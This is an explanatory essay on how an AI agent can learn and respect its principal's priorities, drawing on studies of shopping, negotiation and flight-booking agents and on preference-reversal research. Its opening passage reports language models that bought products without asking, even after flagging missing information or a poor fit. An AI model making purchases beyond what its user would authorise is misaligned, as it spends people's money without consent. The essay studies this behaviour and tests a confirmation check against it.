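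Sixteen language models judged similar cases after being told that the purchase was theirs to complete and that the user did not want unnecessary messages. When information about the user's main worry was missing or contradictory, some models bought the product anyway, and in 60% of those purchases the model had itself flagged the problem. When the product was a poor match for the user's taste, the models still bought it 89% of the time. People were divided about those cases, but only 29% of their judgements allowed an automatic purchase.

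The models did much better when the user set an explicit limit. They almost never bought anything priced 20% above the stated maximum, and even the models most prone to buying stopped. A clear instruction therefore seems to restrain these models far more reliably than their own inferences about what the user would allow.

Limits of this kind have to come from the user, because people disagree about what an agent may do. Agreement among the fifteen was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shimizu and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's judgements. After 30 to 40 judgements, its median accuracy in predicting whether that person would allow an automatic purchase was 0.79. But an agent that always asked would often have been right too, since people withheld permission in 75% of the judgements about clothes and half of those about hotels. The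 model also transferred poorly from clothes to hotels. For the one person who judged every case, accuracy fell from at least 0.83 within a domain to about 0.32 across domains.

An agent that must stay within its authority still has to learn about its principal, because the limits of that authority are partly personal. When it is unsure, it can safely ask before paying. The researchers also tried a middle course, in which a separate model checked whether the product information was good enough and made the agent ask if it was not. This stopped every purchase based on missing or contradictory information and led to 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 if the agent had always asked. The gaps were easy to catch because the researchers had planted them, and the check was not tested on real shopping sites.

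### Good procedure and poor service

A firm could write a careful policy, follow it exactly and still get its clients poor results. It could also neglect the policy and rely on the paperwork to look respectable. ESMA reports that some firms in some EU countries had not documented why they chose their venues, could not properly show that they had followed their own policies, and described those policies to the public only in general terms. These are failures to follow the procedure, so they show that a written policy is weak evidence of what a firm does, but not that the procedure fails when firms follow it.

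Money can also influence choices that a policy leaves open. Some American brokers receive "payment for order flow", a fee from the trading firms to which they send customers' orders. Mondaq's *FINRA cautions firms on best execution and payment for order flow* reports that FINRA reminded firms not to let such payments interfere with best execution. But if two venues both look acceptable under a broker's policy, an outsider may find it hard to tell whether the broker chose one for the fee. A ban on the payments is easier to enforce, because nobody has to prove that a payment changed the broker's choice. The original text of Article 27 contains a partial ban, which applies when accepting payment for routing orders would break the rules on conflicts of interest.

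Liu's tests give the clearest case of an agent that breaks no rules but is of little use. A "hardball" program that never made a concession had no recorded breaches of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. The other side nearly always walked away, so the program achieved faithful success in only 13% of scenarios, mostly those where the right outcome was no deal. Similarly, when Liu gave one language model instructions from an earlier loyalty benchmark, it committed fewer breaches, but it reached a deal in only 26% of negotiations instead of 59%, and its rate of faithful success fell by 7 percentage points.

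An agent can satisfy a list of prohibitions by doing nothing, so the list also needs a duty to make an effort. Liu measures diligence but leaves it out of the main score. That score detects the hardball program only because it also requires the right outcome. Best-execution law combines effort and outcome in a similar way. Under Article 27, firms must regularly assess whether their venues provide the best possible result for clients, and correct any shortcomings. For a retail investor, they can measure that result in money. For the laptop, the nephew could show that he had not picked the dominated option, D, but his aunt could not use this kind of check to learn whether he should have picked A or C.

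More checks also mean more paperwork. Most respondents to ESMA's consultation warned that its draft would make execution policies longer and add to the information overload clients already face. ESMA replied that the standards concern firms' internal policies and do not change what firms must tell clients. That answers the worry about overload, but it also means that most clients would never see the extra analysis done for them.

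## Whether stable priorities exist and can be recovered

Learning from the aunt's past choices, asking her and limiting regret all assume that she has settled weights her nephew doesn't yet know. Sceptics raise two objections. Her choices may fit many different sets of weights, however many he sees. She may also have no settled weights, and work out her answers only when somebody asks. More data would partly resolve the first problem but not the second.

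### What choices leave open

Utility has no natural scale, and in the choice model the nephew can offset any change of scale by changing β. He can settle on scores out of 10 and weights that add up to 1, but he still doesn't know how careful his aunt is. A careless person with strong preferences can therefore behave exactly like a careful person with weak ones, as these two possible aunts do:

| | Careless aunt | Careful aunt |
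|---|---|---|
| Weights on cost, speed and likelihood | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.42, 0.34, 0.24 |
| β | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Takes A over B | 83% | 83% |
| Takes A over C | 71% | 71% |
| Takes C over B | 67% | 67% |
| Takes C over D | 60% | 84% |

An observer can infer from how often a person makes mistakes how close her options are in value to her, but only if he already knows β. If the nephew doesn't know it, he could watch his aunt choose between A, B and C forever without learning whether she is the careful or the careless one. This doesn't matter for the present errand, because A is best for both. It would matter if a new workshop offered a same-day repair for £100 with a 60% chance of success. The careless aunt would still be better off with A, by 0.8 points, but the careful one would be better off with the new workshop, by about 1 point.

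The last row of the table suggests a remedy. C beats D whatever her weights are, so how often she chooses D shows how careless she is. But she would probably notice that D is worse on cost and likelihood and no faster, and make fewer mistakes than the model predicts. The nephew would then overestimate her care in harder choices.

An agent also learns nothing about a trade-off that his principal never has to make. Suppose she is choosing a repairer, and every repairer has the same score for speed as for reliability because good workshops are both quick and reliable. Her utility would then be (w₁ × cost score) + ((w₂ + w₃) × speed score), where w₂ and w₃ are her weights on speed and reliability, and the agent could infer only their sum from her choices. He couldn't tell whether she cared about speed and not reliability, or the reverse, until a quick but careless workshop opened.

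### When the ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much unlimited data of several kinds can reveal about a reward function. It also gives a test for whether the remaining ambiguity matters. It doesn't matter if every reward function that fits the evidence leads the agent to the same decision. In the example of the two aunts, the ambiguity is harmless when the options are A, B and C, but it matters once the new workshop opens.

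Skalse and colleagues' results support the earlier point that mistakes are informative when the observer knows how they arise. With unlimited noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, an observer could work out the reward of everything that can happen, but with perfect comparisons could learn only the order of a person's preferences. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the mistakes. They also assume that β is known, and without it the observer could not determine the scale of the rewards.

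Knowing the order of someone's preferences is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. The nephew may know that his aunt prefers a late repair that works to a quick one that fails, but he can't tell from this how much she would pay to raise the chance of success from 60% to 90%. Skalse and colleagues find that, for most other kinds of evidence, ambiguity about preferences does no harm if the agent only needs to find the best course of action in the environment where it gathered the evidence.

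The guarantee can fail when the environment changes. The researchers prove that, for many kinds of evidence, a reward function can fit everything an agent saw in one environment and still recommend almost any behavior in another where actions have different consequences. This result requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself. Combining two sources of evidence reduces the ambiguity if they leave different questions open, but the common sources overlap considerably in what they leave open, so evidence from several environments may help more. For the nephew, such evidence could be a purchase in which his aunt had to choose between speed and reliability.

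### Separating what she wants from how she errs

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a problem that varied choices don't solve. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the actions. If the aunt always takes the cheap workshop, several explanations fit:

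- She cares mostly about cost and chooses well.
- She has no preferences and takes the cheap one out of habit.
- She wants an expensive repair, and reliably does the opposite of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer assumes nothing about the planner, because some possible planner would produce the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. This is true even if the observer can predict everything the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that an agent with no idea of the true reward function can't guarantee that its regret will be less than half of the worst possible.

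When many explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that absurd explanations are very simple by this measure. Once a program contains the aunt's behaviour, adding that she wants to do exactly what she does takes little extra code. Reversing both her wants and her planner also takes almost none. A sensible explanation needs more detail because it has to record how strong each bias is. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

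The claim that sensible explanations are too complex to be selected is a conjecture, which the paper supports with examples but doesn't prove. The basic argument is still sound, but its practical importance depends on what the observer may assume. The nephew assumed from the start, rather than learning from his aunt's receipts, that she prefers cheaper, faster and more reliable repairs. This rules out the possibility that she wants an expensive repair and always chooses wrongly. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions* and accept that a few of them might be enough. They argue that people must already share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about who is being irrational. Their result therefore counts against learning preferences from behaviour alone, but allows for learning them from behaviour combined with reasonable assumptions about people.

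The ordinary choice model treats mistakes as random, so it may misjudge a person's priorities when her mistakes consistently favor one factor. Suppose the aunt's real weights are 0.3 for cost, 0.3 for speed and 0.4 for likelihood, so that C is best for her. Repair websites put the price in large type, and she chooses as if cost had a weight of 0.5, so she usually takes A. The model would estimate her cost weight at about 0.5, and the estimate would become more certain with every purchase, because someone whose weight really was 0.5 would choose the same way.

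The nephew could look for other evidence, such as whether she regrets her cheap repairs or chooses differently when a website puts the success rate first. But he has to decide that her regret, or that choice, is a better guide to what she wants than her usual behaviour. That is also a normative assumption, though most people would probably accept it.

### When the question changes the answer

The sceptics' other objection rests on experiments in which people gave different answers to questions that should have been equivalent. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing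 $2, for an average of $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between a safer bet and a long shot in each pair, and after about an hour of other work they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A person with settled preferences should ask more for the bet she chose. But 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. They hadn't been indifferent when they chose, since they rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong).

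Random mistakes cannot explain this, because in the simplest model of careless answers the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. Students chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%. An agent using the choice model with β could assume any level of carelessness in its aunt and still not reproduce this imbalance.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then tried to make reversals as unlikely as possible. They gave 14 students long individual instructions, had them answer everything three times with reminders of their earlier answers, and paid them their winnings, up to $8. Six students still reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five did so sometimes. In another experiment, 66 students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of a selling price. This weakened the effect, but 46 of them still reversed more often in the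 expected direction than in the other. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* describes the reversals the pair later found among casino patrons.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough to allow for the odds. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. Both kinds of answer can be steady even when they conflict. In one transcript, a student chose a near-certain 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600 all three times. Yet he priced the near-certain bet at 400 points each time and the one he had rejected at 500, 650 and 550. Repeating only one of the questions would have confirmed his answer to it without revealing the conflict.

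The researchers also explained the inconsistency to 11 of the students who had played for money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more changed only when the experimenter showed how she could keep taking points from them by trading the bets back and forth at their own prices. Two refused to change either answer and insisted that both reflected their true feelings. The nine who changed may have discovered a mistake, as defenders of settled preferences would say, or they may have given in to the experimenter, who pressed them harder the longer they resisted.

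### More weight to the most important factor

The form of the question also matters for trade-offs that don't involve a gamble. Psychologists call answering a trade-off question *matching*. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) found that people give more weight to the more prominent factor when choosing than when matching, which is called the *prominence effect*.

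Suppose cost is the most prominent factor for the aunt. If the nephew asks how much she would pay for C's shorter wait and better odds, she might again say £120, which favours C. But if he shows her the two offers together, she might well choose A. He would then reach opposite conclusions about which offer she prefers, depending on how he asked, even if she answered carefully both times.

*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that the difference extends to other tasks. People gave the prominent factor as much weight when judging how strongly they preferred one option as they did when choosing. They gave it less weight when stating a monetary equivalent, and rating scales fell in between. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* suggests that this is because people give the prominent factor more weight when trying to tell options apart than when trying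 to make them equal.

Psychologists disagree about why people's stated preferences depend on how they are asked. Tversky and colleagues propose that the task changes how much weight people give each piece of information. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) had people rate the attractiveness of gambles and name buying prices for them, but the results did not fit this theory. They concluded that the task changes how people combine the information. If they are right, an agent can't convert one kind of answer into another just by adjusting the weights. On either theory, the agent would have to decide which kind of answer to act on.

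A choice can also depend on which other options are available. Simonson and Tversky propose that an option is more appealing in the middle of a set than at an extreme. When the aunt sees A, B and C, C is in the middle on cost and speed. If B closed, C would become the expensive, quick option, and she might switch to A. She wouldn't switch if she chose by a weighted sum, because removing B changes neither A's score nor C's. So if she chose C from all three, the nephew can't be sure she would choose it from a shortlist of two.

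Such effects could be large enough to outweigh a real difference between options. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, students asked on average $3.56 more for the long shots than they were worth, though no bet was worth more than $4.45. But the bets in each pair had almost the same average payoff. When one repairer is far better than another, any sensible way of asking should identify the better one. Lichtenstein and Slovic also remark that rough methods may serve people well in a world that is not designed to exploit them.

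### Evidence that preferences last

People who argue that preferences are stable can cite studies that measure the same people repeatedly. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled data on the risk attitudes of 579,114 people. For each kind of measure, they estimated *reliability*, the share of variation between people that is not random error.

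| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| What people say about themselves | Whether they are generally willing to take risks | 0.61 |
| How often they do risky things | How many times they drank alcohol in the past week | 0.60 |
| What they do in a set task | How often they pick the riskier lottery | 0.25 |

Some habits were much steadier than average. Reliability was 0.91 for smoking, but only 0.18 for questions about ethical risks. At least for some attitudes and habits, people differ in lasting ways. If the aunt has always been more cautious than her neighbours, her nephew has some reason to expect her to be so this year.

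This evidence rebuts only part of the sceptics' case. The student in the transcript also gave steady answers, yet his two sets of answers contradicted each other. Bagaïni and colleagues found that different measures of risk attitude agreed poorly, and questioned whether they capture the same thing. But noisy tasks inevitably produce some disagreement. By the usual formula, measures with reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 can't correlate above about 0.39, even if both measure the same attitude. Low agreement is therefore weaker evidence against settled preferences than it looks, and weaker than reversals that run mostly in one direction, like those with the bets.

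These studies also do not measure how people trade money against time. Someone can stay equally cautious relative to her neighbours while the amount she would pay to avoid a day's delay changes from week to week.

### What the weighted sum leaves out

Some apparent instability may come from the model and not from the person. The weighted sum adds points for likelihood to points for speed, but the chance of success multiplies the value of a working laptop. Suppose the laptop is worth v pounds to the aunt once it works, each day's delay takes d pounds off that value, and she pays whether or not the repair succeeds. Then:

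value of a repairer = chance of success × (v − d × days) − price

At the prices and waits given earlier, C is better than A when v + d is more than about £167. If each day costs her £5, A is better by £3.50 when the laptop is worth £150, and C is better by £71.50 when it is worth £400. Her tastes are the same in both cases, but an agent that fitted a weighted sum to each would conclude that she had started to care more about likelihood.

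For a single errand, the weighted sum is still a good approximation. With the £400 laptop, ten extra percentage points are worth £40 if the repair is immediate and £36 if it takes eight days, so a fixed weight would do little harm. The nephew should be wary of using the same weight for a cheaper machine.

The formula above also assumes that only the average matters to her. With the £150 laptop, A gives her a 60% chance of gaining £50 and a 40% chance of losing £60. C gives her a 90% chance of gaining £15 and a 10% chance of losing £110. Someone who dreads a failed repair might take C, while someone who can't afford to lose over £100 might take A. Both could fairly call themselves cautious. A single weight on likelihood can't separate these attitudes from the value of the laptop.

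Some people don't trade the factors against each other. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) reviews a theory of choice called *elimination by aspects*, in which a person takes one feature at a time and discards every option that lacks it. The aunt might refuse to wait more than a week, which removes A, and then choose C because it is the cheapest of the rest. Her nephew could also explain this choice by assuming that she weights the factors equally. If A then cut its price to £10, equal weights would favour A by 7.67 points to 6.33, and he would send the laptop there even though she would reject A at any price because of the wait.

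An agent can model these features by multiplying by the chance of success, adding a number for her attitude to risk, or allowing for cut-offs. But each addition gives it something else to learn from the same few receipts, which makes the ambiguity worse. Asking her is often easier. Her answer to "Would you wait eight days if it were nearly free?" would show whether the week is a firm limit or a rough way of saying she's in a hurry.

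### Following the norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that an AI system serving one person in a particular role should follow the ideals or criteria that suit the role, rather than treat preferences as the target. A system with one narrow task would follow criteria for that task, and a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare or rate a model's answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that these raters are judging answers against standards such as harmlessness, so the preferences they express are evidence about those standards, not about a reward function in their heads. The usual description, by contrast, is that the model learns what the raters prefer.

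The proposal has an advantage when the aunt's answers conflict. If she would pay £120 for what C offers but takes A when she sees A and C side by side, there may be no fact about which answer reflects her true weights. Her nephew can still follow a norm, such as showing her the conflict and letting her decide, or going by the choice she made with the real quotes in front of her. Legal duties such as best execution are already norms of this kind for some human agents.

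But a good assistant is supposed to serve the person it works for, and what serves the aunt depends on how much she minds waiting and paying. To serve her well when he can't reach her, her nephew still has to work out her priorities. He could instead follow a fixed rule, such as always choosing the most reliable repairer within a normal price range. He then wouldn't need to know her priorities, but the rule would be wrong for customers who want the cheapest repair.

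Someone also has to learn what the norms are, and people's judgements about norms are open to the same doubts as their choices. Raters may share a bias, and the wording of a question may change their verdicts. A developer can collect judgements from thousands of people, whereas the nephew has evidence from only one aunt. With that many judgements, errors that differ from person to person should largely cancel out, but shared biases would remain. People may also disagree about the norms themselves. In Shimizu and colleagues' study, the fifteen judges disagreed about when a shopping agent could buy without asking.

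### What would settle the dispute

An experiment could test the factual part of the disagreement. Researchers would estimate each person's weights in several ways, such as from choices and from trade-off questions, and repeat the measurements some weeks later. They would then check how well each set of weights predicted what the person chose from new options when spending her own money. Xie, Wu and Chen (2022), in *Discrete choice experiment with duration versus time trade-off*, used part of this design in a health study. They gave a sample of the Chinese public eight trade-off tasks and ten choice tasks, and interviewed people again after two weeks.

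If people have settled weights, the methods should agree apart from random error, and weights from either method should predict the new purchases about equally well. If people work out their weights when asked, each method should be best at predicting answers to its own kind of question, and the methods should keep differing in the same direction. The researchers would first need to try models that include risk attitudes and cut-offs, because a poorly fitting weighted sum could make stable priorities look as if they had changed.

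If the methods disagreed, behaviour alone could not show which answer should count. The researchers could show people both answers and ask which they stand by, with less pressure than Lichtenstein and Slovic applied, then check later whether they still chose the same one. Treating that answer as the right one would be a normative assumption, but an agent could defend that assumption to the principal because she had chosen the answer herself.

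For delegation, the most useful thing to know would be how often the different methods pick different options on real errands, and how much people mind the difference. If the aunt's answers nearly always lead to the same repairer whichever method her nephew uses, he can act well without knowing whether she already had her weights or worked them out when he asked.

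## Whether people convey priorities better by choosing or by telling

The nephew might have his aunt's past choices, her instructions, or both, and it would help him to know which is the better guide. Ellis and Huang tested this in early 2026, using a language model as the agent and gambles instead of repairs. They were worried that an agent asked for "the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington", for example, could book a non-refundable ticket with a very long layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out.

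### Thirteen choices and a page of instructions

The participants were 267 adults in the United States. Each first made 13 choices, each between two gambles. The screen showed the possible winnings and their chances, along with a few summary figures such as the average payment. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, with their 13 choices still in view and at least a minute to write. Finally, they made 13 new choices between similar pairs.

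For each person, the researchers set up two agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. One agent received the 13 choices and the other received the instructions, and each predicted the person's 13 new choices. Some of the bonus payments depended on what the agents picked, so vague instructions could cost participants money. Participants didn't know that the researchers would compare the agents' predictions with their new choices. If they had, some might have followed their own instructions to make the agent look accurate.

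Ellis and Huang left out 23 people who had pasted text into their instructions, because someone else or an AI might have written it. They also left out six whose instructions contained nothing useful, such as "select A". Real users write instructions like these too, so leaving them out probably makes instructions look a little more effective than they are.

| What the agent or model had to go on | New choices predicted correctly |
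|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Choices from two easy questions | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, in a standard economic model of risk | 75% |

The three-point lead of choices over instructions is very unlikely to be luck (p < 0.001), but it is small. Out of 13 new decisions, the agent given the person's choices got about 9.6 right, and the agent given instructions got about 9.2. An agent that knew nothing about the person still got 65% right, because many people like the same gambles. Choices added nine percentage points to that and instructions added six, so the instructions conveyed about two thirds as much.

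The economic model describes each person's attitude to risk with a single number and allows for random errors, as the nephew's choice model does. Its lead over the language model could have been due to chance, and the two made the same prediction 80% of the time. The language model therefore seems to have interpreted the choices competently, but it extracted no information from them that a simple formula would miss.

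Two choices on the harder questions were enough to match the written instructions, and further choices added less and less. Two choices on easy questions were not enough, because one gamble was plainly better and nearly everybody took it. This is encouraging for an agent that can pick its own questions, as in conjoint analysis, but less so for one that has only old receipts, since two of those could easily be as uninformative as two easy questions.

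### Why the instructions did worse

The instructions could have failed because written descriptions convey attitudes to risk poorly, or because people wrote poor descriptions. To find out which, Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions from each person's 13 choices, using the same information and guidance that the person had. An agent that received only this text was right 73% of the time, about as often as one that received the choices themselves. A written description can therefore convey nearly all the useful information in the choices.

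Claude's texts averaged 1,546 characters and the participants' averaged 239. People wrote "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude, while Claude wrote "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as they did. Some of the gap may come from effort, since few people will write a page about gambles for a bonus of a few dollars.

The researchers also found that the two agents' accuracy differed less when a person's instructions resembled Claude's. This evidence is much weaker, because the relationship was significant only at the 10% level and accounted for about 1% of the variation. Even for instructions identical in meaning to Claude's, the fitted line predicts a typical difference in accuracy of about eight points in either direction.

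In Lin and colleagues' flight experiment, participants' words were a better guide to their preferences than their choices were, but the researchers had assigned the preference weights, so participants only had to describe them. Ellis and Huang's participants first had to work out their own attitude to risk. The two experiments suggest that telling works well for people who already know their priorities in some detail, but the tasks differed in many other ways, so this conclusion is tentative.

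### Which people do better with which method

Choices gave the more accurate agent for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, and the two agents tied for the rest. Thirteen questions are too few to show that people come in two types, or that an agent should find out which type it is serving. The two agents disagreed on a quarter of the questions on average. At that rate, even if choices gave everybody exactly the same small advantage, chance would put choices ahead for just under half of people and instructions ahead for about 30%, which is close to what happened.

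Some of the variation does seem to be real. Six of the first 13 questions tested for a kind of inconsistency that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Suppose someone prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40. Dividing both chances by four gives her a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. By the standard theory she should still choose the $30, but many people switch.

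Participants could show up to four such inconsistencies, and three quarters showed at least one. The two agents were about equally accurate for people who showed none. With each additional inconsistency, accuracy was 4.1 points lower for the agent with the instructions and 2.6 points lower for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more inconsistencies have more complicated preferences, which show up in their choices even if they can't describe them. But careless people would also show more inconsistencies, and they might write worse instructions.

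The participants were poor judges of which agent would serve them better. Before making their new choices, they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that turned out to be more accurate, which is not reliably above the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.133). If all of them had picked the agent given their earlier choices, 62% would have been right.

Most people picked the agent they expected to do better, so their mistakes came from their expectations. On average, those who picked the agent based on instructions thought it was ahead when it was behind. Those who picked the agent based on choices were right that it was ahead but greatly overestimated its lead. In Zhu and colleagues' bargaining game, too, groups did not earn the most with the most popular kind of help.

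Because there were so few questions, even someone who understood herself perfectly could not have foreseen which agent would win on those 13 gambles, so a score of 56% doesn't prove that people lack insight. But it gives the nephew a reason to be careful if his aunt says her note covers everything.

### When the choices and the instructions conflict

Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, and the main results were much the same, though GPT wrote worse descriptions of people than Claude did. GPT reached 71% accuracy with the instructions it wrote from participants' choices, no better than with the participants' own instructions. It reached 74% when it used Claude's descriptions instead.

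The models also differed in how they handled conflicting evidence. The agent that had the choices and the agent that had the instructions made different predictions in 25% of cases with Claude and 28% with GPT. When a single agent had both kinds of evidence in these cases, it went with the instructions 67% of the time with Claude and 49% with GPT.

Ellis and Huang connect this to training. Anthropic trains Claude partly on written principles, which Ellis and Huang interpret as giving priority to what users say they want, while OpenAI relies on people's ratings of answers. That is a plausible guess, but the companies' models differ in many other ways, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of training.

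The published figures also allow a rough estimate of which evidence was more reliable. Each question had two options, so exactly one agent was right whenever the two disagreed. For Claude, the overall accuracies imply that the agent with the choices was right in about 57% of the disagreements, so Claude leaned towards the slightly less accurate evidence. When the two agents agreed, they were right about 80% of the time.

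That need not be a fault. If the aunt writes "don't take risks with this one" but her past choices were often risky, an agent that obeys her may predict her next choice badly and still do what she asked. The experiment measures prediction, so this would count as an error. An agent with both kinds of evidence could also ask her when the two conflict. It would then interrupt her in only about a quarter of decisions, those where its best guess is little better than chance.

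### One goal, many sets of instructions

People who want the same thing can give very different instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that haggled over a used 2020 Toyota Camry. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created $4,000 for the two sides to divide.

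Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buyer's agent and one for a seller's. They saw examples of good and bad instructions and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. Their bonus rose with the share of the $4,000 that their agents won. Since everyone had the same goal, differences in taste or attitude to risk should not have affected the results.

The results still varied widely. The most detailed figures come from *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, which sells simulated AI shoppers and uses the study to promote them. It reports that 299 people wrote instructions and 304 negotiated with each other directly. Every agent ran on the same model, and each buyer's agent negotiated with the sellers' agents in a tournament. About 73% of the variation in how the agents divided the money came from who had written the two sets of instructions.

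According to eLLMo, the variance in outcomes was 16.5% higher when agents negotiated than when people negotiated for themselves. About 35% of the human deals split the gain equally, compared with about 14% of the agents' deals.

Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to get an AI agent to pursue one's own goal. But the 73% measures the effect of particular texts, and each person wrote only one text for each role, so the results don't show whether a weak text came from a poor writer or from a good one who happened to write badly that time. In Imas's slides on the study, the lasting personal characteristics that the researchers measured account for only about 17% of the variation, while a numerical representation of the wording accounts for 63%.

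Instructions mattered much less in an experiment at Anthropic, in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the negotiating style people asked for barely affected the results, but the model did. A stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average. Imas and colleagues, by contrast, found that better models made little difference. Anthropic's *Project Deal* explains that Claude interviewed the employees and the company built each agent's instructions from their answers. This may have evened out differences in writing skill, which is one possible reason the results differed.

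An interview might help the aunt in the same way, because she would only have to answer questions. But a short interview conveys a limited amount. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude chatted with each participant for about five minutes about what they liked to read. The agent's ranking of ten books then agreed with the participant's own on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because of what the agents didn't know about the people they represented.

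### A test with cost, speed and likelihood

The car experiment doesn't test how well people convey their own trade-offs, because the researchers supplied the goal. The gambles do, but every outcome was a sum of money, so an agent had to learn little beyond the person's attitude to risk. For an errand, it has to learn at least two weights that can vary separately, and two choices might not be enough. More factors would also make instructions harder to write. But a single sentence such as "I must have it by Friday" can rule out half the repairers, and an agent might need to observe many choices to discover the same limit. The three-point gap could therefore grow, vanish or reverse for errands.

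Ellis and Huang's scoring method may also favour choices. It treats people's later choices, made between similar gambles in the same session, as their true preferences. When people's answers depend on how they are asked, this gives an advantage to the agent that sees their choices, whichever answer people would stand by on reflection. The researchers acknowledge that true preferences can be unclear when choices and statements diverge, for example because someone is impatient in the moment, and leave such cases to future work.

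An experiment on real errands could deal with both problems. Researchers could recruit people who need something repaired, give each of them a repair budget and let them keep whatever they don't spend. Participants would choose one repairer from each of a dozen or so pairs, with prices, waits and success rates varying independently, and would also write instructions. Half would write first, so that their choices could not shape their instructions. The same model would then pick from a new set of real offers four times, given only the choices, only the instructions, both, or neither. A fifth run could use the person's past purchases instead, to check whether ordinary receipts are as useful as well-designed questions.

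Participants would also make their own picks from the fresh offers, and the researchers would book one repair at random from all the picks. If an agent's pick differed from the participant's, the researchers would ask how much she would pay to switch to her own, which would measure her regret in money. They would also show her the pick based on her choices and the pick based on her instructions, without revealing which was which, and ask which she preferred. They would repeat a few questions to measure how consistently people answer, since that limits how accurate any agent can be.

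If picks based on people's choices did better than picks based on their instructions, both at matching people's own picks and in this blind comparison, choices would be the better guide for errands of this kind. If they did better only at matching, and people preferred the picks based on their instructions when they saw the two side by side, then at least part of the advantage that Ellis and Huang found would probably come from their scoring method. Repeating the whole procedure a month later would also show whether the same people do better with instructions both times, which 13 gambles in one sitting cannot show.

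## Whether AI agents infer priorities or fill in their own

An AI agent can have good evidence of its principal's priorities and still barely use it. If it books the cheapest flight for a traveller who usually pays for comfort, it may have learned nothing from her past bookings, or it may weight price heavily for everyone. A single booking can't show which explanation is right, so researchers test agents on many principals whose priorities the researchers control.

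### Five rounds of flights

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) adapts Lin and colleagues' flight task for this purpose. A language model acts as the booking assistant of a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, the user has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. That makes 624 possible users, excluding the one with no preferences on any feature. Some want long or expensive flights, so their weights can be negative, unlike the aunt's.

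After each round, the researchers checked the assistant's recommendations on 100 new sets of three flights. For comparison, they built a "Bayesian assistant", a program that treats all 624 users as equally probable at first, then applies Bayes' rule exactly, as the nephew did with his aunt's weights. They also had people act as the assistant for 48 of the users.

| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
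|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

The best language model needed five rounds to reach the accuracy that the Bayesian assistant had after one. Extending the task to 30 rounds brought no meaningful improvement. Asking the models to reason step by step or describing the flights purely in numbers did not solve the problem either.

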